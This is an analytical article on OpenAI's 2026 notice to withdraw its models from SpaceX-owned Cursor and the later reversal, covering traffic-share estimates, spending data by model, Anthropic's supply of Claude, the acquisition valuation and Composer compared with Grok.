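The xAI case is more relevant. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) explains that xAI had used answers from OpenAI's models to train Grok. Cursor's users generate many such answers, covering debugging, code review and tool use, all of which would make good training data for a coding model. SpaceX now owned both the editor that the answers passed through and a model that could learn from them. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

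OpenAI also had motives it didn't mention. IDC argues that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor* describes the notice as an escalation of the feud between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had failed in May. These motives don't make the stated one false, since the distrust rested partly on Musk's own testimony.

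Beam AI, a software vendor, collected the replies on its blog. Michael Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI accounted for 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the companies were still negotiating. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI answered that "it boils down to trust". Musk said he couldn't care less. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Cursor a trusted partner and said Anthropic was expanding its computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor.

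After a shutoff, developers could still have used GPT models in the editor by entering their own OpenAI API keys and paying OpenAI directly. IDC points out that they would have lost Cursor's model selection, billing and routing for those models. New subscribers would have paid about the same, because by November they were already paying list price for outside models.

Cursor had no obvious legal protection either. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

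### What 5% of traffic means

Truell was negotiating, so he had a reason to quote a small number. The figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate that it would earn more than $1 billion a year from Cursor. If OpenAI handled 5% of the traffic, and its models cost Cursor the same per unit of traffic as everything else, Cursor's total model bill would have been $20 billion a year, five times the annualised revenue that Asplund gives for June.

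OpenAI's models cost more than the average, since part of the traffic went to Composer. Usage of GPT models may also have fallen between the spring, when OpenAI made its estimate, and late August. "Traffic" could also mean requests instead of tokens. It might then include the many tiny predictions that Cursor's Tab feature makes, in which case GPT models' share of agent work would be well above 5%.

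The 5% of traffic that went to OpenAI's models didn't necessarily come from 5% of users. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, found that the top 10% of Cursor's users accounted for nearly two thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Suppose traffic means tokens, and that the people who used OpenAI's models used nothing else. They would make up less than 1% of Cursor's users if they were all typical of the top 10%, or about 13% if they were all typical of the other 90%. More than a million people use Cursor every day, so the number of annoyed customers could range from several thousand to well over a hundred thousand.

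The other 95% can't simply be credited to Claude. It was divided among Claude, Composer, Grok, Google's models and open-weight models, and Truell's reply gave a share only for OpenAI. The best available substitute is spending data from Vantage's *Model index*, which covers Vantage's customers wherever they bought their models. These are the leading entries for part of August 2026:

| Model | Share of spending |
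|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% |
| Cursor Grok 4.5 | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% |

The five Claude models in the table accounted for almost 85% of spending. Shares of spending overstate the use of expensive models, though. Grok 4.5 was much cheaper than Opus 4.8, so its share of tokens was probably higher than its 3% share of spending. Grok 4.5 had also climbed five places in a month.

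Grok seems to have become more widely used inside Cursor since the company called it sparsely used. IDC wrote in early September that Grok 4.6 had gained "meaningful adoption" there in the three weeks since its release, but gave no number.

Vantage's customers may differ from Cursor's, but if Cursor's users had similar preferences, losing Claude would have hurt Cursor far more than losing GPT models.

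### Why Anthropic kept supplying Claude

Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf and xAI's developers. The State of AI reports that Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's access to its API in summer 2025 in a dispute over benchmarking. Brown still promised Cursor more capacity within hours of OpenAI's notice, although these cutoffs gave Cursor reason to expect trouble once it belonged to xAI's parent company.

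IDC's explanation is that Anthropic needs SpaceX's GPUs. Anthropic rents a good part of SpaceX's capacity to keep up with demand. Gergely finds this ironic, since SpaceX also makes Grok, a direct rival to Claude. If Anthropic had stopped selling Claude to Cursor, it would have risked its relationship with SpaceX, which supplies it with scarce GPU capacity.

Anthropic may also have had a simpler reason. Cursor was still a large customer, and programmers who lost access to GPT models there would probably have used Claude more. Brown's timing fits this explanation as well as it fits IDC's.

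If IDC is right, the purchase made Cursor's supply of Claude safer than it had been in March. Cursor alone could offer Anthropic only revenue, which mattered less as Anthropic grew. SpaceX can also offer computing capacity. But this protection depends on SpaceX's contract to rent GPUs to Anthropic. It would weaken if Anthropic found enough GPUs elsewhere, or if SpaceX decided it needed the rented ones to train Grok.

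### The extension and the December agreement

OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting Cursor off, and at the end of November AlternativeTo reported that access continued with no expiry date. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that replaced the planned shutoff. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models stay in the editor and that more developers and businesses will get access to Astra.

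The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI said that technical progress by the two teams had made this possible, but did not describe it. *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The protections suggest that OpenAI's worry about its outputs was genuine. If it had only wanted to help Codex or hurt Musk, better safeguards would not have changed its mind, although better payment might have.

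The freeze on new models probably hurt Cursor more than the deadline did. OpenAI was already quoting prices for GPT-6 models in October, but Cursor announced the full GPT-6 family, including Astra, only on the day of the new agreement. Cursor's subscribers therefore seem to have gone without some of OpenAI's newest models for part of the autumn, unless they used their own API keys. Programmers switch tools easily, so a company can lose customers if it goes a few months without the latest models, even if it keeps the old ones.

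Cursor had worried since the Windsurf case that a supplier might withdraw its models, and in August OpenAI gave notice that it would. OpenAI gained the right to do so only because Cursor had changed hands, in the same deal that ended Cursor's shortage of computing. OpenAI's complaints were all about Musk's companies. It had worked with Cursor for nearly four years and wrote of its "enormous respect" for the team, and there is no sign that it would have cut off an independent Cursor.

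After the Windsurf case, Cursor's founders could have foreseen this risk when they granted SpaceX the option, and they may have judged it acceptable. In an August article, Constantin called OpenAI's leverage "thinner than it looks", because Cursor already offered Grok 4.5 on every plan. On that view, in-house models could not stop a supplier from leaving, but they made its departure less damaging.

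### What Cursor got for its models

In March, VentureBeat put Cursor's valuation at nearly $30 billion. Investors were discussing $50 billion in April, and SpaceX's option set the price at $60 billion. Composer 2 came out just before the valuation doubled, but the timing alone doesn't show how much the model contributed to the increase.

Composer showed that Cursor could train a competitive model as well as resell other companies' models. SpaceX had the GPUs, but few programmers chose its model, so a team with that skill was very valuable to it. SpaceX put the team to work on a joint model within months. Asplund describes the purchase as combining a fast-growing software company with clusters of more than 700,000 GPUs, which is a reason to buy Cursor for its users at least as much as for its models.

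Cursor's revenue, which grew by about a third between February and March, also explains part of the higher price. SpaceX paid 22 times March's annualised revenue of $2.7 billion. OpenAI's abandoned purchase of Windsurf, which depended heavily on other companies' models, would have cost about 30 times revenue. Windsurf was much smaller, and buyers often pay a higher multiple for a small company that might grow fast, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that Cursor's own model earned it a premium.

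There is even less evidence that Composer gave Cursor bargaining power over its suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices later in 2026, but for all their customers. Composer's main effect on Cursor's negotiations was probably that the company was under less pressure to finish them quickly.

### Depending on an owner

As an independent company, Cursor could choose its base model, rent GPUs from any host that had them and move to another if it disliked the terms. SpaceX now controls the computing, the brand and the choice of which models to train, so Cursor can no longer switch hosts.

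SpaceX, as Cursor's owner, is in some ways a better partner than a supplier like Anthropic, because it loses when programmers leave Cursor, whereas Anthropic gained when they left for Claude Code. As long as SpaceX wants to sell coding tools, it has good reason to give Cursor cheap computing and good models, but its priorities could change. Cursor also inherited SpaceX's disputes, as OpenAI's notice showed within two weeks.

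Cursor also gave up some of its appeal. Ehsan (2026) argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral among models. In October, SpaceX began selling Cursor in a bundle with Grok and X Premium, the paid version of its social network, and on 30 November it dropped the Cursor name. The logo, the editor and support for outside models stayed, according to *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026).

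Cursor's subscriptions already favoured its own models when Composer 2 came out, and the current billing rules favour Composer and Grok more strongly. Programmers can still choose Claude, Gemini or GPT models, so their choice has hardly narrowed.

Neutrality also mattered to the suppliers. In March, Anthropic and OpenAI competed with Cursor's editor, and Composer was available only there. Both now sell to the maker of Grok, a general model that competes with theirs everywhere. OpenAI agreed to keep selling only with stronger protections on its outputs, and other suppliers may ask for the same.

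### Composer's place beside Grok

In April, Cursor said Composer 2 reached "frontier-level performance" at a fraction of other models' cost. By August, when it introduced Grok 4.6, it described Composer more modestly. The announcement, posted on Cursor's forum by thddrew, recommends Grok for difficult work with many steps and calls Composer "our fast, cost-efficient model for everyday coding".

The gap has since grown. Cursor and SpaceX trained Grok 4.7 on a larger base than Grok 4.6, with a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor reports that Grok 4.7 solves 48.6% of the tasks in CursorBench 4.1 at its extra-high effort setting. Composer 2.5 solved 27.7% on version 4.0, which is close enough to version 4.1 for a rough comparison. Grok 4.7 can also take in 256,000 tokens at once, or 500,000 in a long-context mode, compared with 200,000 for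 Composer.

Composer's advantage is still its price. In Cursor's usage data from mid-2026, Gergely found that Composer cost about a fifth as much per line of code added as Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The data is a useful check on the benchmark results because it comes from real work, though programmers probably gave Composer the easier jobs.

Cursor has not released a new Composer model since May, while three versions of Grok have come out. Composer 2.5 still runs on Kimi K2.5, a base model from January. To replace it, Cursor could ask Moonshot AI for permission to use Kimi K3, or build a small, cheap model from Grok. Using Grok would end Cursor's reliance on Moonshot.

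Small models from Anthropic and OpenAI now undercut Composer's list price, so its remaining price advantage comes largely from Cursor's billing rules. Subscribers on the new plans pay extra for outside models, which keeps Composer cheaper for many of them.
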